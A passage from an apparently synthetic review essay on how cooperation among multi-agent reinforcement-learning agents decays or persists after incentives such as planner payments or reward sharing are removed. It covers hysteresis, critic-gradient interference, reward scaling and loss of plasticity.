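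Tit-for-Tat, which copies the partner's last move, is not stable in this model. An agent that values the future enough does better against it by cooperating unconditionally. But if both agents cooperate unconditionally, neither punishes defection, so each can again gain by defecting.

Cooperation that survives the end of a bonus in a repeated game still depends on the remaining incentives. If the benefit in the example fell from 5 to 2, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift would need a discount factor above 1, which is impossible, and Grim Trigger would need one above 0.5. Cooperation's survival after the bonus ended would be little evidence that it would also survive this drop in the benefit.

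### Hysteresis in groups of people

Laboratory experiments with people have found similar loops. In *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, Romero (2011) divided 128 students into 32 groups of four. Each group played 60 rounds in which every member chose a high effort of 6 or a low effort of 1.5. Each member earned the lowest effort in the group minus a cost c times their own effort. For any c between 0 and 1, everyone choosing high effort and everyone choosing low effort are both equilibria, as in a Stag Hunt.

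In half the groups, Romero gradually raised the cost from −0.05 to 1.05 and then lowered it back. The other half went through the reverse sequence. So each group passed through c = 0.5 twice, for three rounds each time. The table shows the share of those rounds in which all four members chose high effort.

| Sequence of costs | First time at c = 0.5 | Second time at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low, high, low | 85% | 56% |
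| High, low, high | 13% | 69% |

People behaved very differently in the same game depending on what came before. In the second sequence, temporarily cutting the cost raised successful coordination from 13% to 69%. In the first sequence, 66% of individuals still chose high effort at c = 0.99, even though it could earn them only about 4 cents more than low effort and would lose them $4.44 if even one member of the group chose low effort.

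The simple loop does not explain the gap between the 56% and the 13%. Both figures come from groups that had just faced costs above 1, where low effort is always better, so they should be similar if only the most recent equilibrium mattered. A plausible explanation is that people in the first sequence remembered their earlier success and expected it to return. This is an example of path dependence, a broader pattern in which the order of experiences affects where learning ends. Path dependence also includes order effects in language-model training, which need not involve a partner.

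Brandts and Cooper, in *A Change Would Do You Good*, found that groups with low incentives to coordinate usually settled on an inefficient outcome. Higher incentives improved coordination, and later reductions had little effect on groups that had already reached a higher effort level. This fits the idea of a loop. However, large increases worked no better than small ones, which fits less neatly with the calculation that an increase should work only if it is large enough to outweigh fear. The increase may have worked mainly as a signal for everyone to try high effort at the same time. Independent learning agents would not necessarily treat it as such a signal.

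Studies can also overestimate the effect of history. Al-Ubaydli used randomisation to test whether a history of inefficient play makes an efficient outcome harder to reach. It does, but comparisons based on naturally occurring histories exaggerate the effect, partly because cautious people choose the safe action both early and late. Their early choices predict their later ones without causing them. Romero's comparison is less prone to this problem because the experimenter set the sequence of costs. The same precaution makes sense with artificial agents, because comparing runs that happened to reach cooperation with runs that did not may reveal a difference between the agents rather than an effect of past incentives.

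### Holding the partner fixed

Hysteresis among learning agents does not require any of them to value cooperation. In Stag Hunt, each agent keeps cooperating because the other does.

A learned value would also produce a loop. Suppose that a period of cooperation leaves an agent acting as if each cooperative move earned it v extra points. The agent would have started to cooperate when the bonus for cooperating exceeded the payoff gap, but it would stop only when the bonus fell to v points below the gap. This loop would look much like one produced by self-interest.

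The two explanations make different predictions if the experimenter replaces the learning partner with one that cooperates with a fixed probability q, whatever the agent does. For an agent driven only by reward, the switching point is then q × greed + (1 − q) × fear in both directions, so the loop disappears. A loop due to the value should remain, with a width of v. For the Stag Hunt above, with q = 0.5 and v = 0.5, the predicted widths are:

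| | Both agents learn | Partner held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 2 | 0 |
| Reward plus an acquired value | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The first column applies only if both learning agents have acquired the value. The numbers also hold only if further training does not erode it. If it does, the loop will shrink over time even if the value was real at first.

Holding the partner's strategy fixed also removes the Q-learners' odd cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Their estimated value of defecting dropped because both agents switched to defection together. Against a fixed partner, defecting keeps earning more than cooperating, so its estimated value stays higher and the agent defects.

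Comparing the two switching points is important because an agent can cooperate with the fixed partner out of self-interest. Geng and colleagues describe a game in which mutual cooperation keeps the environment productive and any defection degrades it in the next round. Cooperating costs 1, and its benefit to the partner is 5 in the productive state and 2 in the degraded one. Agents with a discount factor above one third can sustain cooperation in both states. Such an agent would also cooperate with a partner fixed at constant cooperation, because doing so protects its own future rewards. Once it had learned the best response, it would switch at the same bonus in both directions, even though its cooperation might look like a value.

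Slow learning can leave a loop even with a fixed partner, and changing the bonus more gradually does not always shrink it. For the one-parameter policy gradient learner, the accumulated advantage of one action over the other determines when cooperation crosses 50%. Slowing the whole experiment lengthens the training that builds cooperation and the training that undoes it by the same factor, so the loop stays the same. To distinguish a reward-driven agent from one with a lasting value, the experimenter would instead have to hold the bonus just below the switching point and wait. The reward-driven agent would eventually defect, while the other would continue to cooperate.

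Testing an agent with a fixed partner could also fail to reveal that the agent has come to care about its partner's payoff. Wolpert and colleagues assume that a player responds to an inanimate system just as it would to people who choose each action equally often. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that cares only about its own reward, since the payoff gap depends on the partner only through q. But an agent that cares about its partner's payoff might have no reason to cooperate with a simple program that gains nothing from it. A better substitute would be a frozen copy of the original partner, as long as its moves do not depend on what the agent does. The agent would then face the same kind of partner and the same payoffs as before, but its choices could no longer change how often that partner cooperates.

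## Experiments that switch the incentive off for small agents

Researchers have rarely taken an incentive away from agents that had already learned to cooperate and then let those agents keep learning. The planner experiment by Baumann and colleagues is the most direct test. After the planner was turned off, mutual cooperation fell to 0.48% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to 53.8% in Chicken, but it held in Stag Hunt, where cooperating was still the better choice. Later experiments change the reasons to cooperate in other ways, but most start with untrained agents and so do not measure decay.

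### How the planner works

The planner's objective is the two agents' total reward, not counting its own payments. Paying an agent therefore does nothing for the total directly. It helps only by changing what the agent learns, so the planner looks one learning step ahead. It works out how its payments will change each agent's next update, and how that update will change the total. In symbols, it adjusts its own parameters φ by

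Δφ = η_p · Σ η_i · (∂²V_i^pay / ∂φ ∂θ_i) · (∂V / ∂θ_i)

The sum runs over the agents, η_p and η_i are step sizes, V is the total reward, and V_i^pay is what agent i expects to receive from the planner. The last factor is positive if more cooperation by agent i would raise the total reward. The middle factor measures how a change in the payment rule would change that agent's learning update. Their product moves the payment rule in the direction that makes the agents learn to raise the total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the total is 2 + 2p₁ + 2p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two agents' cooperation probabilities, so more cooperation always raises it.

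The planner is also penalized slightly for the incentives it hands out, which is why they shrink. Suppose it needs to make cooperating x points more attractive to an agent that cooperates with probability p. It can reward each cooperative move with x points, which averages px per round, or fine the agent x points for each defection, which averages (1 − p)x. At the starting level of 25% cooperation, rewards average 0.25x and fines average 0.75x. When each agent cooperates 99.35% of the time, which gives 98.7% mutual cooperation, rewards average 0.99x and fines average 0.0065x. A fine slightly above 1 point outweighs the payoff gap in this game, so the planner can keep cooperation going with fines that average less than 0.01 points per agent per round.

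However, whether the payments shrink depends on the details of the planner. Ji, Qin and Lei (2023), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, rebuilt the planner as a student project and also got two agents to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their planner kept raising its payments towards the maximum of 3, even when they penalised large payments. When they made the penalty too strong, the planner paid nothing and the agents defected. They attribute this to the one-step approximation, which makes the planner's objective increase linearly with the payment.

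The original planner also did worse when it had to estimate the effects of its payments from sampled play. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was only 61.3%, and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31 points. Baumann and colleagues ran the switch-off test with the planner that used exact values, so the agents were cooperating about as much as the method can make them when the second phase began.

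### What the averages after the switch-off conceal

Mutual cooperation is the probability that both agents cooperate, so it can be close to zero while one of them still cooperates fairly often. The reported total rewards make it possible to work out how often that happened. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two agents together earn 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. In Chicken the totals are 6, 5.5 and 2. Combining these values with the reported averages gives the following outcomes after 4,000 episodes of play without a planner:

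| Game and history | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, after a planner | 0.5% | 29% | 70% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, never a planner | 0.004% | 1% | 99% |
| Chicken, after a planner | 54% | 45% | 1% |
| Chicken, never a planner | 4% | 94% | 2% |

The first row implies that the average agent still cooperated about 15% of the time. The two agents' cooperation can't have declined in step, because mutual cooperation would then have averaged at least 2%, not 0.48%. In some runs, one agent must have defected almost always while its partner still cooperated fairly often and earned nothing for it. A small difference between the agents when the incentive was switched off could produce this, since a policy gradient learner takes longer to stop cooperating if its odds of cooperating are higher at that point. So the collapse in the Prisoner's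 Dilemma was large, but less complete than the rate of mutual cooperation suggests.

In Chicken, almost all of the lost mutual cooperation turned into one agent defecting while its partner still cooperated. Two separate learners should end up with this outcome in that game, and the pairs that never had a planner had nearly reached it. The wide spread across the ten runs suggests that the pairs that once had a planner were at very different stages of moving toward it.

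In one version of the Stag Hunt experiment, the planner could only move reward from one agent to the other. Mutual cooperation averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 45.3 points. Seven runs near 99% and three near zero would give almost exactly these figures, and a split like that is expected in a game with two stable outcomes. Baumann and colleagues do not report switching this planner off.

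### Why the timings do not fit the simple formula

The agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma gave up cooperation much faster than the earlier one-parameter calculation predicts. Baumann and colleagues describe the same update rule that the calculation assumes, plain gradient ascent, with a step size of 0.01. Under that rule, an agent that starts at 99.35% cooperation with a payoff gap of 1 would need about 16,200 episodes to fall to 50%, and after 4,000 it would still cooperate about 99.1% of the time.

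The agents that never had a planner also stopped cooperating faster than the formula predicts. An agent that starts at 25% should still cooperate 2.6% of the time after 4,000 episodes, but these agents cooperated only about 0.6% of the time. A step size about four and a half times the stated one would roughly fit both results. But it would also leave mutual cooperation in Chicken at about 98%, far above the observed 53.8%. Something other than the step size must therefore have differed from the idealised rule. One possible cause is noise, either from sampled actions or from the critic, the part of the program that learns to estimate the agents' returns.

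A curve of cooperation after the incentive was switched off would help to settle this, but the paper gives only the endpoints. The agents may have started to defect within a few hundred episodes or kept cooperating for most of the 4,000. The experiment shows that one-parameter learners can lose nearly all mutual cooperation within as many episodes as they had spent learning it.

### The same planner in richer games

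A switch-off test needs agents that already cooperate, and the planner has had trouble producing them outside games with two moves. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) tried the planner on the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. If both agents pick up coins of either colour, they earn zero points on average.

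Over 250,000 episodes, agents with a planner picked up somewhat more of their own colour than the 50% expected of greedy agents. None of the five runs reached full cooperation, and in one an agent earned less than it would have among greedy agents. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* calls the training process "brittle". It does not describe switching the incentive off in this game, and there would have been little cooperation to decay.

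Ji and colleagues also tested two other grid games, Gathering and Wolfpack, and found that agents trained with the planner cooperated about as often as agents trained without it. In Wolfpack, a wolf that catches the prey alone earns 1 point, but if two wolves are close by at the catch, each earns 5. The planner could give at most 0.05 points per time step, much less than the 1 point for an apple or 5 for a joint catch, so weak incentives may partly explain the lack of effect.

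### Adding players to a shared resource

The reason to hold back can also weaken gradually, as it did in an experiment from *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025). In its Commons Harvest game, agents earn 1 point for each apple they pick. Apples regrow faster when more remain in a patch, and an emptied patch never recovers. The researchers first trained a single player, then added others, up to seven, with 9,000 episodes at each stage.

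An agent alone in the orchard bears the whole future loss from picking too many apples. If seven agents share the orchard equally, each still gets the full value of an apple it picks but bears only about a seventh of the future loss. All five runs kept good results with two to four agents, but results collapsed with five to seven. Agents gained at first by taking more apples, but once every agent did it, they stripped the patches early and all earned less.

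This is a case of decay, since the agents had learned restraint and kept training as it stopped paying. It is not quite a case of lost cooperation, because the restraint began as self-interest in an agent with nobody to cooperate with. More players also make it harder to coordinate, whatever the incentives. The next part of the experiment suggests that coordination was not the main problem. With seven players throughout, Willis and colleagues made each agent keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. They started from the selfish agents and lowered s in steps:

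| Share of own reward that each agent keeps | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| 46% | 208 |
| 33% | 295 |
| 29% | 540 |

The orchard was just as crowded at 29% as at 46%, so the change in incentives must account for most of the recovery.

They also put agents that had only played alone straight into the seven-player game. These agents took longer to learn to cooperate, but they did so even when they kept a slightly larger share than the selfish agents needed for recovery. The agents' starting point thus seems to have affected whether they cooperated at the same level of sharing. If so, existing cooperation might survive a partial cut in sharing. The experiment didn't test this, because it only lowered s and never raised it again after the recovery.

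A second game, Clean Up, would offer an even stronger test. In it, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and cleaning itself earns no reward. Before reward sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode and left once apples appeared. With sharing, one of them became a full-time cleaner that picked no apples and got all its reward from the others. The researchers did not try ending the sharing, which would have cut this agent's reward to zero unless it changed its behaviour.

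The third game, Externality Mushrooms, shows how easily persistent cooperation can be misinterpreted. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2 points, split equally among all players. A lone agent gets more from green, but with five players, an agent's immediate reward for eating green is only 0.4 points. Agents that trained through the stages still ate more green mushrooms than agents that started in the five-player game, which ate almost only red ones.

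The first group still had an incentive to share, even though the immediate payoffs favoured selfishness, so its sharing does not show that a habit persisted after the incentive ended. When Willis and colleagues mixed the two kinds of policy and compared the agents' rewards, agents generally did better with the cooperative one. Eating a green mushroom makes more green ones grow, and every player benefits when somebody eats those later. The agents that started with five players would have gained by switching to the cooperative policy, but they had not discovered this delayed benefit.

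### Rewards that change during training

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, studied agents that reward or penalise one another. The agents started untrained, and the game's payoffs changed while they learned. The four payoffs kept the same order, so the game remained a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the changes affected whether the incentives agents gave one another were still large enough to matter.

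One of the methods they tested, MATE, uses tokens of fixed value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent two tokens, and a lone defector loses one token to its partner. With a token value of 1 and rewards multiplied by c, the payoffs in the paper give a greed (the gain from defecting against a cooperator) of c − 3 and a fear (the gain from defecting against a defector) of c − 1. Cooperation can therefore hold in a single round until c reaches 3, after which defecting always earns more. In one schedule, c rose steadily from 1 to 5 over 4,000 epochs (each a batch of ten episodes) and passed 3 at epoch 2,000. This would remove the incentive for agents that had learned to cooperate by then.

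Cooperation among MATE agents deteriorated under this schedule. But it also deteriorated when the rewards shrank to about 2% of their original size, which should favour cooperation by making the tokens relatively more valuable. A weaker incentive therefore can't be the whole explanation. The curves also average 20 runs that began with untrained agents, so they don't show how often agents lost cooperation and how often they never learned it.

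The paper's own method, DRIVE, ties the incentives to the rewards. An agent that has done better than it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average and that reward, and both agents use this difference to adjust their rewards. If one agent keeps exploiting the other, the exchange in effect swaps their payoffs, so the defector gets S and the cooperator gets T. Greed then becomes S − R and fear becomes P − T. Both are negative in any Prisoner's Dilemma, even if the rewards are multiplied by a positive constant.

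Three of the four schedules had little effect on cooperation under DRIVE. The fourth multiplied rewards by a wave that reached zero at around epochs 785, 2,356 and 3,927, when the agents had almost no reason to prefer one action over another. Cooperation under DRIVE dipped at those points and then quickly recovered, whereas cooperation under MATE did not recover from its dips. These interruptions briefly removed the incentive, but they were much too short to show where cooperation would settle if the incentive stayed away. Altmann and colleagues expect mutual defection to become possible again if the exchange breaks down completely. They argue this from the structure of the method and do not test it on agents that have already learned to cooperate.

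In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024), the agents also started from scratch, and the incentives varied from one game to the next. Two players each hold 4 coins and decide whether to invest them. The game multiplies the invested coins by a factor f and splits the result equally, so keeping the coins earns 4 − 2f more than investing them. Keeping them earns 3 points more at f = 0.5 and 1 point more at f = 1.5, while investing them earns 3 points more at f = 3.5. Each agent sees f with random error.

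This uncertainty made agents cooperate less, even in games where cooperating was best for them. One possible reason is that agents learned from the average payoff across games. If the factors 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3.5 came up equally often and an agent could not tell them apart at all, keeping the coins would earn 0.75 points more on average, and a reward-driven agent would learn to defect in all four games. Orzan and colleagues found that a reputation system and an extra internal reward both restored much of the cooperation.

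The agents learned one policy for many games, so a low rate of cooperation in some games is not decay. The result is still relevant to incentive removal, because an agent that can't easily tell whether an incentive still applies may stop cooperating where cooperation still benefits it and keep cooperating for a while where it doesn't.

### Taking away the partners or the shared reward

The mix of training partners can also give agents a reason to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, the agents that learned to cooperate played half of their games against another learner and half against simple programs with randomly chosen habits. They did not know which kind of partner they faced, so they had to work it out during the game and adapt.

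Two variants of the training ended in mutual defection. One left out the simple programs, and the other told the agents who their partner was. In both cases the agents no longer had to learn to identify their partner from its moves. An agent with that ability adapts during a game, so its partner can gain by steering it towards cooperation.

The agents in both variants started training from scratch and never learned to cooperate, so their defection is a failure to learn. To measure decay, the experimenters would have had to remove the simple programs after the agents had begun to cooperate. They came closest to this when they trained pairs of extorters against each other without these programs. With one of the two learning algorithms, some pairs moved towards cooperation and later returned to defection while the payoffs stayed the same.

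In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) withheld an incentive from agents that had learned to cooperate, but only during tests. In training, Baker randomly varied how much of their rewards the agents shared in each episode and gave each agent a noisy reading of those amounts. In the tests, the agents played the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and were told that they shared no rewards. They still cooperated with copies of themselves, and they defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

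These tests used frozen agents, so they can't show whether cooperation would last if training continued. There are two reasons to expect at least some of it to survive. With two agents, the random draw put each of them on its own in about half of the training episodes, so they already had plenty of practice without shared rewards. Cooperation can also earn more reward than defection in the ordinary game. Baker used R = 2, P = 0, S = −2 and T = 4, with a 90% chance of another round, and with these payoffs permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation when that chance is at least 50%.

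### One-number agents and a single measurement

The planner results may not generalise to agents with memory, such as Baker's, whose recurrent networks could carry information from one round to the next. The one-parameter agents in the switch-off test could not punish a defector, so nothing could replace the planner's fines once those stopped. Agents with memory might have learned to retaliate while the planner was active, and could then have kept each other cooperating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their cooperation might also have collapsed, and the test on one-parameter agents provides no evidence for either outcome.

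Baumann and colleagues tested one set of payoffs for each of three games. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, greed and fear are equal, so there is no hysteresis loop, in which cooperation depends on past incentives as well as current ones. An experiment with more fear than greed could test for a loop by lowering the incentives in steps, which would also show how long the agents take to respond to each step.

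Measuring how fast cooperation decays would take little more work than measuring where it ends up. The experimenters would need to record each agent's probability of cooperating at regular intervals, since a measure of mutual cooperation can miss one agent that is still cooperating. They would also need to vary how long the agents cooperate before the incentive is switched off. If the delay before collapse grew with the odds of cooperating at the switch-off, this would support the vanishing-gradient explanation. If the delay stayed about the same, something else in the learning algorithm would have to determine the speed of the collapse.

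## Cooperation lost while it still pays

Continued training can destroy cooperation even while cooperating still earns more than defecting. So a decline after an incentive ends is hard to interpret without a comparison run in which the same agents train for just as long with the incentive in place. Baumann and colleagues have no such run for the Prisoner's Dilemma, since they always turned the planner off after the first 4,000 episodes. Their Stag Hunt agents, which kept cooperating after the switch-off while cooperating still earned more than defecting, are a partial substitute. But each of those agents had a single parameter, which only set its rate of cooperation. In a large network, an update made for another purpose can also change how the agent acts.

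Reinforcement learners sometimes get worse at tasks that have not changed. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), an agent learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, but its performance got noticeably worse after about 200 episodes in all five runs. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that agents gradually got worse on several simulated control tasks, though not on others. Those agents used PPO, a common policy gradient method, with Adam, an optimiser that adapts each parameter's step size to its past gradients.

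### Measuring how long cooperation lasts

Hao and colleagues looked for the same problem in agents that had already learned to cooperate. They used two small games, each played by two agents that shared one network.

In the exchange game, MinEx, each agent is better at producing a different good and needs both. In one version, an agent can make 4 units of the good it produces best or 1 unit of the other, and 15% of anything it gives away is lost. An agent's reward is the square root of the product of the two amounts it ends up with. Working alone, it earns 1. If both specialise and trade half their output, each keeps 2 units and receives 1.7, which earns 1.84. An agent that keeps everything while its partner still gives earns 2.61. The earlier formula for permanent retaliation gives a threshold of (2.61 − 1.84)/(2.61 − 1), or about 0.48. The next round has a weight of 0.89, so cooperating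 pays. It also pays in the other two versions, but in one the weight exceeds the threshold by only 0.015.

The other game, CleanUp-lite, is a small version of Clean Up, the river-cleaning game described earlier. The starting policy was trained to imitate a scripted cooperative teacher and passed the cooperation test in 99.4% of 512 episodes.

As before, cooperation counted as lost after five failed tests in a row. To pass a test in MinEx, the agents had to specialise in the right goods, exchange them evenly and gain enough from doing so. In CleanUp-lite, they had to earn at least 5 points together, pick at least 5 apples and keep pollution below a limit. Cooperative agents earned almost 14 points, so a small drop in earnings did not count as a failure.

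Some runs were still cooperating when training ended, just as some patients in medical trials are still alive when the trial ends. *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* calls such cases censored, meaning that the event had not happened when observation stopped and may or may not happen later. A survival curve shows the share of cases without the event at each point in time. *Restricted mean survival time* (Royston and Parmar, 2013) describes the restricted mean as the average survival up to a fixed time, which equals the area under that curve. If one run loses cooperation halfway through training and another never does, their restricted mean is 75% of the training period. Unlike a count of failures at the end, this measure distinguishes early losses from late ones.

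### How a critic can disturb an agent's actions

Many policy gradient agents use a critic's estimate of returns as their baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual combined loss that training reduces:

L = L_policy + c_v · L_value − c_e · L_entropy

L_value is half the critic's average squared prediction error, L_entropy rewards randomness, and the constants c_v and c_e set their weights. The critic often shares its early layers with the part of the network that chooses actions, so reducing L_value changes those layers and may change the actions as a side effect. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) reported that this interference can hurt performance. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the two parts come to capture different information about the environment when they have separate layers.

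Hao and colleagues trained copies of the same cooperative policy in three ways:

- **Open:** the critic's gradients change the shared layers.
- **Blocked:** the critic reads the shared layers and keeps learning, but its gradients cannot change them.
- **Critic-free:** there is no critic, and the agent learns from the total rewards of complete episodes.

The open and blocked agents start with identical networks, including their critics. Under plain gradient descent, their first updates to the shared layers differ only by the critic's contribution. The critic-free agents also estimate returns differently, so they are a less controlled comparison.

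### Why the size of the rewards matters

The researchers also multiplied all training rewards by a constant s between 0.25 and 4. This multiplies every return by s, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The retaliation threshold is also unchanged, because s cancels in (sT − sR)/(sT − sP). More generally, multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant leaves its best responses and the game's equilibria unchanged. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) proves that, among changes applied separately to each player and strategy, only changes of this kind preserve the equilibria of every game.

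This holds only if all the rewards grow together. Altmann and colleagues tested LIO, a method in which agents learn how much reward to give one another. It produced high cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma but did worse when the game's payoffs were scaled up, because the rewards that agents learned to give depended on the original scale.

Scaling the rewards changes the updates even though the game stays the same. PPO programs commonly standardise the learning signal for actions by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread, which cancels s, but s remains in the critic's loss. If the critic predicts a return of 10 and the true value is 12, the error is 2. With rewards four times as large, the true value is 48, and even a critic that has adjusted its prediction to 40 is off by 8.

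Hao and colleagues measured the gradients reaching the shared layers in one update. The policy's gradient had a size of about 0.15 at every reward scale, while the critic's grew from 0.22 at scale 0.25 to 8.51 at scale 4. Training weights the critic's loss by 0.5, so the critic's weighted gradient was about 0.7 times the policy's at the smallest scale and 28 times at the largest. Single agents can be sensitive to reward scale too. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that the performance of a standard agent with a critic dropped rapidly when rewards were much larger or smaller than usual.

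### What happened to cooperation

In MinEx, the results after 196,608 steps of training with Adam depended strongly on whether the critic could change the shared layers. Each cell in the middle three columns covers 60 runs, 20 for each version of the game.

| Reward scale | Open: runs that lost cooperation | Blocked | Critic-free | Restricted mean for open runs, as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
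| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 81% |
| 2 | 56 | 4 | 0 | 60% |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 0 | 43% |

At scale 1, the unmodified game, half of the open runs lost cooperation although cooperating was still advantageous. A stronger incentive to cooperate did not visibly protect against this. Across all scales, 60 of 100 open runs failed in the version with the widest margin for cooperation, compared with 45 of 100 in the version with the narrowest.

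The few losses among blocked runs may come from gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole update when its total size exceeds a limit. The critic's output layer counts towards that total. At scale 4, clipping cut the policy's gradient to about 1% of its size in both the open and blocked arms, so clipping alone cannot explain why the open runs did so much worse.

The result was clearer in CleanUp-lite, which was trained by plain gradient descent without clipping. Over 200 updates, 11 of the 20 open runs at scale 4 lost cooperation, and no other run did at any scale, in any arm. Those 11 runs lost it after about 98 updates on average. Another 7 open runs failed at least one test but never five in a row. The average joint reward of the critic-free runs was the same to three decimal places at every scale, as expected if the critic makes training sensitive to scale.

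To test whether the critic's gradients were harmful, Hao and colleagues took frozen cooperative agents and shifted their shared layers slightly in the direction those gradients would have moved them. In CleanUp-lite, this brought the agents closer to failure, as measured by return, apples and pollution. In MinEx, only the flow of goods between the agents clearly worsened, so the evidence that the gradients were harmful is weaker there.

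### When the optimiser is swapped

The pattern disappeared when the researchers swapped the optimisers. With plain gradient descent, all 225 MinEx runs kept cooperating, including the open runs at scale 4. With Adam, all 300 CleanUp-lite runs lost cooperation, including those without a critic. Cooperation lasted 21 updates on average in the critic-free runs, compared with 31 to 60 in the open runs, depending on the scale. Open access for the critic's gradients is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for losing cooperation.

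The CleanUp-lite losses under Adam may even be ordinary decay. Hao and colleagues show that cooperation is compatible with self-interest in MinEx, but they do not show this for CleanUp-lite, where an agent might gain by leaving the cleaning to its partner. If so, agents trained with Adam may have learned the higher-reward policy sooner. Even in MinEx, the calculation assumes that the partner retaliates, and the cooperation test does not check whether it does. But an incentive to cheat without punishment would have affected all three arms, and none of the 300 critic-free runs trained with Adam lost cooperation.

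The main experiments used two compact games and started from one trained policy in each, which is a narrow basis for general claims. Hao and colleagues repeated the CleanUp-lite test with that game's original policy and four slightly altered copies. At scale 4, 19 of 25 open runs failed, and none of the other runs did. Because the copies all came from one policy, policies that independently learned to cooperate might respond differently.

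### Noise from partners and exploration

Exploration can also undermine cooperation even when the payoffs stay the same, as it did in the Stag Hunt of Leonardos and Piliouras. In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) analyse a Stag Hunt in which mutual cooperation earns 5, cooperating alone earns −5 and defecting always earns 2. Cooperating earns more on average only if the partner cooperates more than 70% of the time. They argue that ordinary learners switch permanently to defection once exploration lowers a partner's cooperation rate below that threshold.

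Their evidence for the collapse is weak. In their formula for it, cooperation falls towards the threshold but never crosses it. In one of their experiments, ordinary learners still cooperated more than 90% of the time with a very noisy partner.

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) trained 900 agents with one shared network on a Prisoner's Dilemma played between neighbours on a grid. With the same payoffs, agents that explored more in training cooperated less in later tests, which all used the same low level of exploration. These agents started untrained, so the result concerns learning to cooperate rather than losing cooperation. The result is still a reason to give a comparison run the same exploration schedule as the run without the incentive.

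### Interpreting a fast decline

A fast loss of cooperation after the incentive is removed does not by itself show that agents cooperated only for the reward, because the critic's gradients can overwrite a cooperative policy whatever disposition lies behind it. Suppose an experimenter trains open MinEx agents at scale 4, removes the reason to trade, and sees every run lose cooperation, on average less than halfway through training. Hao and colleagues' agents lost cooperation just as completely while trading still paid, so the relevant evidence is how much faster cooperation declines without the incentive than with it.

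That difference would be hard to see in the open agents at scale 4, since all of them fail anyway. It would also be hard to see in agents that keep cooperating because they can no longer learn. Blocked agents would be better subjects, because at least 56 of 60 kept cooperating at every scale, so additional losses would be noticeable.

Removing an incentive can itself disrupt the critic. In the earlier example of a 3-point bonus for cooperating, a cooperating agent's reward falls from 6 to 3 when the bonus ends. The critic's predictions are then far too high, and the updates that correct them may also change the shared layers. A comparison run that keeps the bonus does not include this disruption.

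A second comparison run could include the drop in reward by keeping the bonus and subtracting 3 points from every outcome. Against a cooperator, cooperating would then earn 3 and defecting would earn 2, so reward would drop by the same amount but cooperating would still pay more. If cooperation collapsed just as fast in that run, the drop in reward would be a more likely cause than the missing incentive.

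## Agents that keep cooperating because they can no longer learn

Cooperation can also outlast its incentive because the agent's network has become hard to train. After long training, a neural network may get worse at learning anything new, a problem known as loss of plasticity. An agent with this problem may keep cooperating after the incentive ends, but it would also keep defecting if it had learned to defect. Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, in which a network loses something it had already learned, so an agent may stop cooperating while cooperation is still rewarded.

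The same agent can forget a skill and lose the ability to relearn it. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk for 50 million steps. Although the task never changed, average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode. It had forgotten how to walk well, and further training did not bring the skill back. An agent that has lost plasticity can therefore still lose old behaviour, and its cooperation persists only if the remaining updates are too weak to disturb it. Hao and colleagues also point out that cooperation can disappear while the policy is still changing.

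### How a network stops learning

Dohare and colleagues found that three changes accompany loss of plasticity: units become inactive, weights grow, and the network's features collapse into few dimensions.

A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. If training pushes the sum below zero for every input that occurs, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then have no effect, so their gradient is zero and training doesn't change them. The outgoing weights get no gradient either, because they multiply a zero. In a digit-recognition test that rearranged the pixels for each new task, up to 25% of the units became stuck at zero over 800 tasks under plain gradient descent. With the Adam optimiser, the default in deep reinforcement learning, the share levelled off at around 60%.

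Learning also slows as weights grow, because an update of the same size changes a larger weight by a smaller fraction. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%. Large weights can also make the error surface steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Steps small enough to avoid overshooting in the steep directions then make little progress in the flat ones.

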